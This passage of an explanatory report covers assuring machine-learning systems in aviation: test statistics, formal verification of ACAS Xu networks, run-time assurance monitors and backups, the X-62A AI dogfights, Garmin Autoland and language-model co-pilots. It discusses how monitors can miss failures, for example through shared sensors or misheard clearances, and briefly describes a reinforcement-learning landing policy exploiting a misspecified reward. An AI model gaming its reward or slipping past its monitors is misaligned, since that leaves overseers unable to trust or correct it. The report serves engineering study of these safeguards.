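- reproducing the advice tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

The consortium found the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. But most had been designed for other purposes, all needed expert interpretation, and none could isolate any of the factors. Tests on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. The consortium recommends using the operational design domain to plan the data, then using the trained model's mistakes to find gaps in the data. For a runway network, an assessor will probably see several partial checks and a written argument, but no single score for completeness.

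### Training and verifying the model

Developers divide the images into three sets. They adjust the network's weights on the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and keep the test set for the version they choose. Without this separation, a network could memorise its training images and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

Cima and colleagues correct a passage in the first CoDANN report that could suggest using the test set during training. They allow developers to evaluate several models on it, but only under careful control. If a team keeps changing its network until the test result improves, the test set gradually becomes training data.

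Verification also includes studying how the network fails. Balduzzi and colleagues examined the network's worst predictions. They also blurred squares of the runway crop to see which parts affected the output most. A detector that relied on a nearby car park would be a concern, even with good test results, because the next airport might not have one. MLEAP studied robustness to changes ranging from individual pixels to the whole scene or scenario.

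### What 38,000 images can show

Suppose that the testers have n independent images drawn from the conditions of service. They count an image as an error if the reported position is more than five metres out. Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the fraction of errors in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

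The testers want to know the error rate to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, so they set ε = 0.01 and make the right-hand side equal to 0.001:

n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) = 7.60 / 0.0002 ≈ 38,000.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works or how many weights it has, but it takes 3.8 million images to know the error rate to within 0.001. In a test of 38,000 images, a condition that makes up 1% of the test has only 380, enough to estimate its error rate only to within 0.1.

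If a model makes no errors on 38,000 test images, its error rate is below about 1.8 in 10,000 at 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as for failure-free flight hours. At ten images a second, this still allows six or seven errors an hour. A single error is usually harmless because the software smooths the position over time, so an error rate per image cannot be compared directly with the FAA's failure rates per flight hour. Someone has to work out how many errors in a row would make the smoothed position misleading, and how often that could happen.

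The result holds for a network that the developers chose before looking at the test images. If they use the same images to pick the best of 100 candidates, the bound has to cover all 100, and n rises to about 61,000. Performance on the training set is poor evidence for the same reason. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, and training chooses among them using the training images. A bound that covered every setting would need about 110 billion images.

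Statisticians have looked for better bounds that relate performance on training data to performance on new data. Balduzzi and colleagues give the general form:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_in is the average error on the training data and E_out is the expected error on new data from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between them is smaller than ε. For a given type of model, ε shrinks as the training set grows. MLEAP reviewed the bounds and warned about misreading them, since some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well it generalises. For now, a separate test set seems to be firmer evidence than these bounds.

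A model with a low average error can also make rare, dangerous errors. If it locates the aircraft perfectly in 99% of images and is off by 100 metres in the rest, its mean position error is only one metre. For landing, the size of the largest errors probably matters more than the mean.

### Why frames from one approach are not independent

At ten frames a second, a two-minute approach produces 1,200 frames, so an aircraft could collect 38,000 in about 32 approaches, which might take a few days. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to those frames because it requires them to be independent.

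Consecutive frames show the same runway under the same sun, through the same lens with the same smear on it. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost. If the errors of any two frames in an approach have a correlation of 0.1, the number of independent frames with the same information is

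1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

The 32 approaches are then worth about 320 independent images, and the margin grows from 0.01 to roughly 0.11.

It is safer to treat each approach as one observation. The share of bad frames in an approach is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average over independent approaches. But the testers then need 38,000 approaches for a margin of 0.01, and 32 approaches give a margin of 0.34.

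In Daedalean's flight tests in Florida on 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 made eighteen approaches on two flights, some of them meant to test robustness. FAA researchers were present. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Even if the eighteen approaches were independent, the calculation above would give a margin of 0.46, and they were not independent because they were all flown on one day in one state. Tests this small can show that the equipment works and reveal unexpected problems, but they provide very little evidence of how often the network will fail.

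Correlated errors also affect the software that smooths the position. Averaging ten measurements reduces the typical error by a factor of about three if the errors are independent, but not at all if they are identical. A filter that assumes errors are independent when they are correlated will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in the position. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the errors remained correlated and tried two filters, a moving average and a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction of the aircraft's motion.

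The same problem can spoil the split between training and test sets. If developers shuffle all the frames before splitting them, nearly identical pictures from one approach end up in both sets, and a network that has memorised them will score well on the test. Developers should keep all the frames from each approach in one set. To claim that the network works at new airports, they should also keep all the frames from each airport in one set. MLEAP lists poor data splits among the common mistakes in development.

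Collecting 38,000 approaches is expensive for a test team but realistic for a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each land four times a day would record 38,000 approaches in about three months, though many would be at the same airports. EASA's draft third issue would let systems run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. A runway network could then process every landing, and the pilots would fly without using its output. Someone would still have to establish the correct answers for each landing, perhaps from accurate satellite positions recorded on board.

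### Conversion to flight hardware and testing again

The network that passes these tests runs on a development computer. Flight computers have less memory and power and must meet aviation hardware standards, so developers have to convert the model. They may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. Each change is small, but the network's output combines a great many of them.

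Developers can apply the earlier evidence to the converted network if they can show that its outputs differ from the original's by no more than a known amount. Suppose the original network's position estimate is within four metres of the truth on a given image, and the converted network's estimate never differs from the original's by more than half a metre. The converted network's estimate is then within 4.5 metres of the truth. Developers can easily measure the difference on test images, but proving a limit for all images is much harder. The W-shaped process therefore requires them to verify the converted model as well, by measuring its accuracy again and checking how much time and memory it uses. A small aircraft approaching at 70 knots covers about seven metres in a fifth of a second, so a delay that long would make an accurate position estimate about seven metres out of date.

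The hardware also poses difficulties. Developers often run neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the agency's web page on the second project, reports that the project also examined whether GPUs could comply with its guidance on airborne electronic hardware and multi-core processors. Daedalean kept that part of the work confidential until January 2024. Cima and colleagues also warn that the development computer and its software can affect the model in ways beyond compiling source code.

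Finally, a separate check establishes whether the developers used the data correctly throughout and whether the data match the requirements. The engineers then return to ordinary system verification.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the steps with the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that the process can provide evidence about performance on unseen data. Their study is the most detailed public account of the process in use. However, Daedalean's staff wrote it, their system was still in the design phase, and they describe the safety assessment as limited in scope. The study shows that a developer can carry out the steps, but not how much evidence a regulator should require at each one.

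### What formal verification proved for ACAS Xu

Tests check only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range. The best-known aviation example of formal verification is ACAS Xu, which MLEAP also studied.

ACAS Xu takes its advice from tables that engineers calculate in advance. The tables are too large to fit easily on certified flight computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in much less memory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then set out to prove properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

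Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One property was that a network's advice must never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone. They proved this for 42 networks, at every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges.

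The proof relies on the structure of the networks, each of which has 300 internal units that compute max(0, x). A unit is "on" when it passes on a positive number and "off" when it replaces a negative one with zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, and checking a property is routine. However, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Reluplex avoids trying them all by leaving units undecided for as long as possible and discarding combinations that the input range rules out. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

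The solver also found mistakes. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice had been a weak left turn, one network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or continuing that turn. The solver produced an input for which the network did neither. Random tests could easily have missed this mistake.

These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that a drone following the advice for a minute will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. The proofs apply only to the exact weights the solver checked, so if developers round the weights for flight hardware, they must prove the properties again or show that rounding cannot break them.

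The networks do not reproduce the tables perfectly either. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design for this problem, Safety Net, which saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data remain correct. This design is possible because ACAS Xu already has a table of right answers, whereas a runway network has nothing comparable.

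### Why camera images are harder

With ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" as a range for one input. The most important requirement for the runway network cannot be stated precisely enough for a solver to check, because nobody can write "the picture contains a runway" as a range of pixel values.

Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take one picture and prove that the network's answer stays nearly the same if any or all of the pixels become slightly brighter or darker. The proof does not cover a picture taken a second later, and if the network's original answer was wrong, the proof may only show that it stays wrong under those small changes.

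Image networks are also harder to verify because they are much larger. The ACAS Xu networks each have five inputs and 300 units, while even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs, and image networks have far more units. Researchers can reduce the computation by accepting approximate limits on the output. In interval bound propagation, the verifier replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates the range of each unit in turn. If two inputs can each vary by 0.1 and a unit multiplies them by 3 and −2, its output can vary by up to 0.5. The method is fast, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because it ignores how the units' values depend on one another. The final range may be too wide to prove anything, even when the network behaves well.

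Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues applied the method to runway detection in *Verification for Object Detection – IBP IoU* (2024). They calculated limits on how much the overlap between the detected box and the correct one could shrink when the picture changed. Their results suggest that verifiers can handle a detector's boxes, not just simple classifications, but the guarantee still covers only small changes to particular pictures.

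Fog, glare and shadows can change thousands of pixels a lot, in patterns that a limit on each pixel does not describe well. Verification is easier when the change depends on one number, such as a single factor that darkens the whole image, because the verifier then has to cover only one line through the space of possible images. Such proofs could help show how much an output changes when the input changes slightly, which the FAA wants to know. Fog is harder to model realistically, and a proof would apply to real fog only to the extent that the model is accurate.

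EASA's draft of June 2026 is similarly cautious. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the agency aims to limit and manage uncertainty rather than require proof of every behaviour. For the runway network, formal proofs can add to the evidence from tests at particular points, but they seem unlikely to replace it soon.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The runway network estimates a position, and people can label the correct one. A developer might instead use reinforcement learning to train a policy that lands the aircraft. There is often no single correct control movement at each moment, only a score for the whole landing. The score can also reward the wrong behaviour. If it penalises hard touchdowns but not long ones, the policy may let the aircraft float halfway down the runway before landing gently.

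Testing becomes harder because the policy influences its own inputs. A small steering mistake moves the aircraft off course, and the resulting pictures, taken from an unusual angle, may lead to a larger mistake. Images recorded while human pilots flew good approaches would miss these situations, so developers have to test complete landings with the policy in control.

Simulation makes this practical. At ten times real speed, one computer could run 38,000 two-minute landings in just over five days. If the testers chose the runway, weather and starting position independently each time, they would know the policy's failure rate in the simulator to within 0.01 per landing, but not its failure rate in real flight. Formal proofs also become harder, because the verifier has to follow the policy and the aircraft through many steps, and the uncertainty in its calculation can grow at each step.

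EASA has so far published only draft guidance on reinforcement learning. There appears to be no accepted method yet for showing that a policy trained this way meets the safety target for hazardous or catastrophic failures without another safeguard.

### Large language models

Large language models fit the W-shaped process least well. A developer who buys one from an AI company usually cannot inspect all its training data, and so cannot show that the data were complete or correctly labelled for an aviation task. The developer also cannot be sure that the test questions were absent from the training data. If they were present, a high score may partly reflect memorized answers, and the sampling bound is no longer a reliable guide to performance on new questions.

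The operational design domain is also difficult to define. A runway picture has a fixed number of pixels, but pilots can phrase a request in countless ways, and the answer may depend on everything they said earlier. Testers could draw 38,000 independent requests from a carefully described source and have experts mark the answers. They would then know the error rate for that source to within 0.01, provided the experts agreed on what counted as an error. The rate could be different for other wordings, languages or emergencies. If the supplier updates the model, the result applies to the earlier version, which may no longer be in use.

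According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. A language model that helps a pilot find a page in the manual might qualify, since the pilot can read the page and check it. For a model that issues flight commands, a developer would also have to show how often the model gives a dangerous command across its whole domain, and that the tests used to measure this resemble the flights it will make.

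## Monitors and backup systems that limit what the AI can do

A developer who cannot show that a trained model is safe enough can limit the harm the model can do. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks a complex function, such as the model, during flight and hands control to a simpler backup when the aircraft nears a limit. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup by ordinary methods, so the safety case depends less on the model.

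The idea of using monitors and backups to limit a system predates today's neural networks. Researchers were calling it the Simplex architecture by 1998, and in 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described it as using simplicity to control complexity, according to the paper *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. They helped revise the standard of the same name, which the standards body ASTM issued as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, although ASTM thinks it may also suit some aspects of crewed ones.

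### How the monitor takes over

Suppose that a trained model flies a small aircraft over hills, and that the aircraft must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. A system built to the standard could repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The model outputs a command, such as a steeper descent. ASTM calls the model the "complex function", meaning one that nobody has assured by accepted aviation methods.
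2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values and compares measurements that should agree, such as altitude and rate of descent.
3. The safety monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still recover after following the command.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command to the flight controls. If not, the switch connects the backup, or "recovery function", which levels the wings and climbs.
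5. Once the aircraft is clear of the limit, the monitor may return control to the model.

The monitor has to act early because recovery takes time. If the aircraft is descending at v metres per second, the system takes t seconds to react, and the backup can slow the descent by a metres per second every second, then the backup must take over at a height of

h = 50 + vt + v²/(2a).

With a two-second delay and a = 2, the minimum height for recovery is 95 metres when descending at 10 metres per second and 190 metres at 20. An aircraft at 150 metres is above the 50-metre limit at either speed, but at 20 metres per second it can no longer recover in time to stay above it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines safety by whether the aircraft can stay within its limits from now on, given what its controls can do.

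Engineers can work out the safe states beforehand, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight. Simulation is more practical for complicated aircraft, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Engineers also have to prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth between the model and the backup, for example by leaving the backup in control until the danger has clearly passed.

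### What developers still have to verify

The monitor, the switch and the backup need the design assurance level that the AI's function would have required. For a Level A function, for example, Nagarajan and colleagues say the run-time assurance components must also meet Level A. EASA does not yet accept trained models at Level A or B, so this approach could help developers of pilotless aircraft by letting conventional code support the part of the safety case that the model cannot. However, ASTM noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions.

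The aircraft is protected only where both the monitor and the backup work. If the monitor has terrain data for one region and the backup needs an airspeed of at least 80 knots, the aircraft must stay in that region and fly at 80 knots or faster. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both work and to use the system only in those conditions.

In return, developers can retrain the model without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that verification does not get harder as the model becomes more complex. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that any unexpected behavior left in the learned component does not affect system safety. This can be true only for hazards that the monitor covers. ASTM also warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

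In some designs, even the backup can be a neural network. In the Black-Box Simplex architecture, the monitor checks each manoeuvre that the backup proposes, and if a new one fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this prevents collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. Like any such proof, this one applies to real aircraft only as far as its equations of motion match how they fly.

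### A failure budget for the AI and its monitor

Some invented numbers show how much a monitor can contribute. Suppose that the AI would leave its safe limits once in 10³ flight hours, and that the monitor and backup together fail once in 10⁴ demands, where a demand is an occasion on which they need to act. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

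The combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour meets the target for hazardous failures but is 100 times too high for catastrophic ones. It is still a large gain, because testers can check both of the rates behind it. About 3,000 flight hours without leaving the limits would show, at 95% confidence, that the AI leaves them no more than once per 1,000 hours. For the monitor and backup, 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support a rate of one failure per 10,000 demands. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same AI, the monitor and backup could fail only once in a million demands, and showing that would take three million demands without a failure. Computers could run that many, but the simulated emergencies would have to resemble the ones the AI actually causes.

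The calculation changes if the AI and the monitor share a sensor. Suppose that both use one altimeter, and that once in 10⁶ hours it reads too high by a believable amount. The AI flies too low, the monitor calculates that there is plenty of height, and the backup never engages. If every such fault ends in a crash, the total is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The altimeter now causes about 91% of the crashes, and improving the monitor hardly helps. The monitor's failure rate in the table includes faults in its own separate altimeter.

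| Design | Crashes per flight hour |
|---|---|
| One shared altimeter | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One shared altimeter, monitor and backup 100 times more reliable | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Separate, independent altimeters | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Separate altimeters, monitor and backup 100 times more reliable | About 10⁻⁹ |

Separate sensors can fail together. Ice can block two airspeed probes at once, and fog can hide the runway from two cameras. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor for this reason. In its design for cars, a conventional program uses laser ranging to look for obstacles that the trained model has missed. This program is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, so engineers can calculate a safe maximum speed.

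The backup can also cause accidents by engaging when nothing is wrong. If it did so once in 10⁴ hours, and one such manoeuvre in 10⁵ ended in a crash, false alarms alone would use up the entire allowed crash rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Designers therefore cannot simply make the monitor more cautious. To reduce unnecessary interventions, Bansal and colleagues' monitor sends the violated limit back to the trained model and checks a second command before taking over.

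### Limits that are easy or hard to monitor

Bank angle, speed and height above terrain are easy to monitor. Sensors measure bank angle and speed directly, and height above terrain can be calculated from the aircraft's position and a stored map. The limits are numbers, and a monitor can use the laws of motion to predict the next few seconds well. A monitor for a 30-degree bank limit could be a few lines of code, which developers could trace and test under DO-178C like other airborne software.

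A misheard clearance is much harder to catch. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet, but the AI interprets this as 3,000. The aircraft descends smoothly at a normal speed, well above the terrain and within every monitored limit, but another aircraft may be crossing at 4,000 feet. No onboard sensor measures what the controller meant, and a monitor that processed the radio call would probably need its own trained model, which could make the same error on the same noisy transmission. Sending the clearance as text would prevent mishearing, and a collision-avoidance system might still detect the conflict with the other aircraft.

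A monitor can catch some attempts to land on the wrong runway. It can compare the aircraft's position with an airport map and detect that the aircraft is lining up with a taxiway, or with a different runway from the one a pilot selected. But if the AI selected the left-hand of two parallel runways after the controller assigned the right-hand one, the monitor would check the approach against the wrong runway.

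The failure budget above leaves out errors like these because they never create a demand on the monitor. If the AI misread a clearance with fatal results once in 10⁵ hours and nothing else caught the mistake, the total could not fall below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however good the terrain monitor was.

### Why a safe backup is harder to find in the air

A car in trouble can usually brake to a stop, which is the only response of the earlier car system that Bansal and colleagues built on. Aircraft that take off vertically can also come to rest somewhere safe. An ordinary aeroplane has to keep moving, so engineers often use a holding circle as its safe state, as Hobbs and colleagues describe.

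Flying in a circle gains time, but it needs clear airspace and fuel, and a pilot or another system still has to land the aircraft. Circling is not possible ten metres above the runway, where the backup has to either finish the landing or climb away. The right choice depends on whether the runway is blocked, how much fuel remains and whether both engines work. A backup that can make that choice may be too complex to verify easily.

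Limits can also conflict. A turn away from a mountain might take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical violation first, as a human pilot would, and may cross the less important boundary as a result.

The risk to people determines which backups are acceptable. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones in which the system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated one. An aircraft carrying passengers could not use this backup.

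A digital co-pilot can hand control to the pilot. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with an automatic backup as the first protection and a pilot who can disconnect the autopilot as the second. In a pilotless aircraft, an automatic backup or a remote operator would have to be able to finish the flight from any point.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

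The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16s since 2014, with the human pilot as the complex function. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

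Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The engineers used a 1995 study of when pilots themselves would pull up, and counted an intervention as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained. They also had to ensure that a failed navigation sensor could not make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

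Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes would show only, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than about 22% of the times it is needed. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of the deaths caused by pilots flying a working F-16 into the ground. It would then fail to prevent one death in 50, which is 200 times the failure rate assumed in the budget above, although the deaths counted may include some from crashes outside the conditions the system covers.

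Auto GCAS does not appear to contain a trained model. Hobbs and colleagues describe a predicted path, a map and one fixed manoeuvre, all of which engineers can inspect.

### The X-62A flights with machine-learning agents

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, flies with trained models. The US military research agency DARPA used it to test AI agents in dogfights. The agents learned by running "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early agents beat human pilots five times out of five in the simulator, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the jet.

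The agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board who could take control. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A began flying against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Breaking Defense, the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot. DARPA claims in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. It is unclear how often the safety software or the pilots had to intervene.

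The flights show that a trained model can fly demanding manoeuvres with safeguards around it, but they provide little evidence about failure rates. Edwards Air Force Base nevertheless presents them as proof that aircraft can use this kind of AI safely. Even if each of the 21 test flights that the base counts had lasted two hours without a dangerous error, the testers could be 95% confident only that such errors occur less than about once per 14 hours. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so no single version flew all 21 flights.

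### Garmin Autoland and its first emergency

Garmin Autoland is a backup system that can choose an airport, fly there, lower the flaps and landing gear, land, brake and shut down the engines. It is available on several types of light aircraft, from single-engine piston aeroplanes to small jets, and RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real-World Emergency Landing After In-Flight Crisis* reports that around 1,700 aircraft have it. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It can also start by itself after erratic flying or an automatic emergency descent if the pilot does not respond, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

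Its first real emergency was on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

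Autoland's automatic radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on. They were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned. The landing therefore showed that Autoland could complete a real emergency flight, but not that it had rescued an incapacitated crew. The incorrect message did no harm in this case because landing was a reasonable response anyway.

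It is unclear whether Autoland contains a trained model. RTTNews says it relies on autopilot technology, and the functions that AIN and the FAA describe do not obviously need a trained model.

Autoland also avoids the problem of misread clearances, because it announces what it will do and controllers move other aircraft out of the way. The FAA describes a 25-second pause after the first distress call for this purpose. At Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, the controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway and told another pilot to hold because the airport was closed. Moving other traffic works for a rare emergency, but a large fleet of pilotless aircraft could not rely on it if its backups engaged often.

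## The digital co-pilot and why developers choose it

A digital co-pilot works with a healthy pilot for the whole flight, whereas Garmin Autoland takes over when the pilots cannot fly or decide not to. Companies use the name "digital co-pilot" for two quite different products. One is an adviser, which finds and presents information and leaves everything else to the pilot. The other is a supervised system, which moves the controls and answers the radio while the pilot watches.

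### Advisers that find and present information

When a warning light comes on, a pilot usually has to find the right checklist in a set of manuals. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested an assistant that does the searching. It runs on an iPad and returns guidance within seconds, according to *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026).

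The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages that a search program has just found and so depends less on what it absorbed in training. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe how an earlier assistant from the same laboratory did this in a flight simulator:

1. The developers convert the aircraft's manuals to text, cut the text into short overlapping passages, and turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
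2. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the aircraft's alert messages, its flight data, the weather and the runways nearby.
3. It turns the query into numbers in the same way and picks the ten passages that match best.
4. A language model, GPT-4o in this case, receives all of this and writes a short recommendation.
5. The pilot reads it, asks further questions if necessary, and decides what to do.

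Three professional pilots tried the system in a simulated Airbus A320neo. On a flight from Miami to San Francisco with a fuel imbalance, it identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. On an approach to Seattle in poor weather with two failed hydraulic pumps, it advised the pilot to land, because more systems might fail if the flight continued. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but they did not treat this as a measure of success, and three pilots are far too few for such a comparison.

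The Seattle advice also shows that an adviser can do far more than look up a page. A pilot can check a quoted checklist against the manual in a few seconds, but may not have time to check a recommendation to continue an approach, because that means thinking through the whole situation again.

In the later, larger trial, the team used a full-motion simulator for rare and cascading failures too dangerous to stage in the air. Then 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two specially written scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed confusing failures. They were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them seems to have appeared since. FlightGlobal's coverage of the trial included no measurements, so it is unknown whether the assistant helped. Even if it misled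 none of the 24 pilots, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would mislead fewer than about 12% of similar pilots in similar scenarios.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) provides some evidence of how language models go wrong at this kind of work. It tests language-model agents in a simulated cockpit against the emergency procedures in each aircraft's handbook. The agents left out steps in repeated runs. They also departed from the handbook where general flying knowledge differed from what that aircraft requires. Both mistakes would be a problem in an adviser because the pilot might not notice them. A checklist with a missing step, for example, still looks complete. The pilot could compare it with the handbook, but would then lose the time the assistant was supposed to save.

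Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. It shares its name with an established memory aid for airline crews (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA chose the software as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in its first "AI Olympics", where conference attendees voted for the winners. Being a finalist does not mean that EASA has approved the software. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning, but it does not appear to have published any trial that tests these claims.

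Private pilots may get a different kind of adviser, one that warns them without being asked. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) includes Daedalean's PilotEye among AI products for general aviation. PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards such as other aircraft. If it reports an aircraft that isn't there, the pilot can discover the error by looking out of the window. But if it misses one, nothing prompts the pilot to look, so a pilot who has come to rely on it may be worse off than one who never had it.

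### Merlin Pilot, which flies and talks on the radio

Merlin, a Boston company, is developing the best-documented supervised system. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* describes a reporter's flight in Merlin's test aircraft, a single-engine Cessna Caravan, in Rhode Island. Someone playing an air traffic controller radioed an instruction, which a language-processing model interpreted. The system replied in a computerised voice, and the aircraft began to turn after the test pilot said "Authorize". The system later flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind while the pilot kept his hands off the controls.

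After interpreting an instruction, the system carries it out much like an autopilot, but it handles more tasks. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024) lists automatic control of pitch, roll, yaw, trim and engine power. Small motors called servos move the elevator, rudder, ailerons and power lever. Before take-off, sensors check that the flaps and trim are in the right position. The ordinary controls stay in place, so the pilot can still fly by hand.

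Language processing is the only part of Merlin Pilot that Merlin identifies as using machine learning. The flight control computer probably runs conventional software, which engineers can trace and test under DO-178C. Language processing may therefore be the hardest part to certify, because an onboard monitor can rarely catch a misheard clearance. Reliable Robotics, a competitor, avoids this problem by having an operator on the ground handle radio calls.

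New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification, in coordination with the FAA. Merlin wants a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an already certified aircraft design. The authority audits the software in four "stages of involvement". Merlin passed the planning stage in 2023, the development stage in October 2025, and the third stage, for the flight control computer and the communication system, in August 2026. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) explains that the regulator has accepted the test evidence for those two components, leaving one stage before final compliance.

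Merlin (2026) also announced that it had concluded an issue paper on the trained language processing. Merlin and the regulator have therefore agreed on what evidence would show the function to be safe, as Collins Aerospace and the FAA did for the cruise-level adviser, but Merlin has not necessarily produced all of that evidence. The agreement looks more significant than the one for Collins because speech is much harder to test than a few numbers. However, Merlin does not appear to have published the severity class or the design assurance level, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the agreed evidence is.

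In October 2024, Merlin planned to have its certificate by the end of 2025, but by August 2026 it was no longer giving a date, AIN reports.

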